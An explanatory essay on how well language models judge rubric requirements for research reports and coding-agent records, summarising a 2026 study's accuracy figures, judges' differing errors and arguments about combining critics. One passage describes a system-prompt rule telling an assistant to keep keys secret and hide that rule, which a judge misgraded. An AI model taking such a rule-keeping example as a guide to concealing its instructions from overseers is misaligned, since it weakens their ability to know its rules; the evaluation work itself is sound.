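Nobody can write a complete set of tests for much of what people ask of language models, such as a research report. A common substitute is a rubric, a list of plain-language requirements that a model checks one at a time. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, compared 18 models' judgments with human labels on 2,458 such checks. The checks covered research reports and records of coding agents' work, and the records were about seven times as long as the reports.

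Each judge's score is the average of its accuracy on requirements that the work met and its accuracy on those that it didn't. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on the reports, at 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 scored highest on the coding records, at 89.4%. Human annotators averaged 94.5% on the reports and 90.5% on the coding records against the final labels, so the best models judged about as well as a trained person.

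If a judge makes both kinds of error equally often, these scores correspond to likelihood ratios of about 18 and 8 for a single approval. But a rubric usually has many requirements. If a judge is right on each one 94.7% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets every verdict on a 20-item rubric right only about a third of the time.

Some errors came from the judge accepting partial evidence. In one simplified example, an assistant had instructions to keep passwords and keys secret and never to mention that rule. It refused to show a key but said a secrecy rule prevented it. The judge approved the response because the key had stayed secret, although the requirement was that the assistant not reveal its instructions.

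The leading judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, made largely different mistakes. Their errors overlapped by an average of 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding records. On the coding records, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional steps as required, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps. On the reports, GPT-5.4 was lenient and Claude Opus 4.7 was strict. The same work could pass or fail depending on which model judged it.

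This gives some support for combining several imperfect critics. Suppose the overlap is the number of requirements both judges got wrong divided by the number at least one got wrong. On the coding records, where the three judges erred about 13% of the time, two of them would then agree on roughly 83% of requirements and be wrong on about 5% of those. A person could check the remaining 17%. The judges' errors are still far from independent, since independent errors at that rate would overlap by only about 7%.

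*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that a model judges long agent tasks better when it scores criteria separately, uses a finer scale and repeats the evaluation, and that this improves the choice among candidate answers. Peng and colleagues found, however, that most of the gain from polling the same judge came within three to five votes. Asking for several verdicts in one call saves money, but on coding records it often lowered accuracy by more than ten points once a call contained four or five requirements.

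Kambhampati is more sceptical about tasks that depend on tacit knowledge, such as improving an essay. No one can write a sound verifier for these tasks. He argues that this makes it easy to mistake a language model for a good critic, because nothing can show that its criticism is wrong. On this view, adding more model critics doesn't verify the result, and a human expert should still make the decision.

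The rubric study can't settle this disagreement because its designers removed the requirements that Kambhampati's argument is mainly about. They dropped about 6% of the requirements as ambiguous or impossible to verify, including those that called for a subjective preference. Even on the remaining, clearer requirements, two groups of human annotators disagreed 9.6% of the time, so human judgment isn't a perfect standard for factual requirements either. Combining critics is reasonable for factual requirements if someone has measured the critics' errors on similar work. On questions of taste, the models can only predict what the user will think, and the result remains unverified until the user looks at it.
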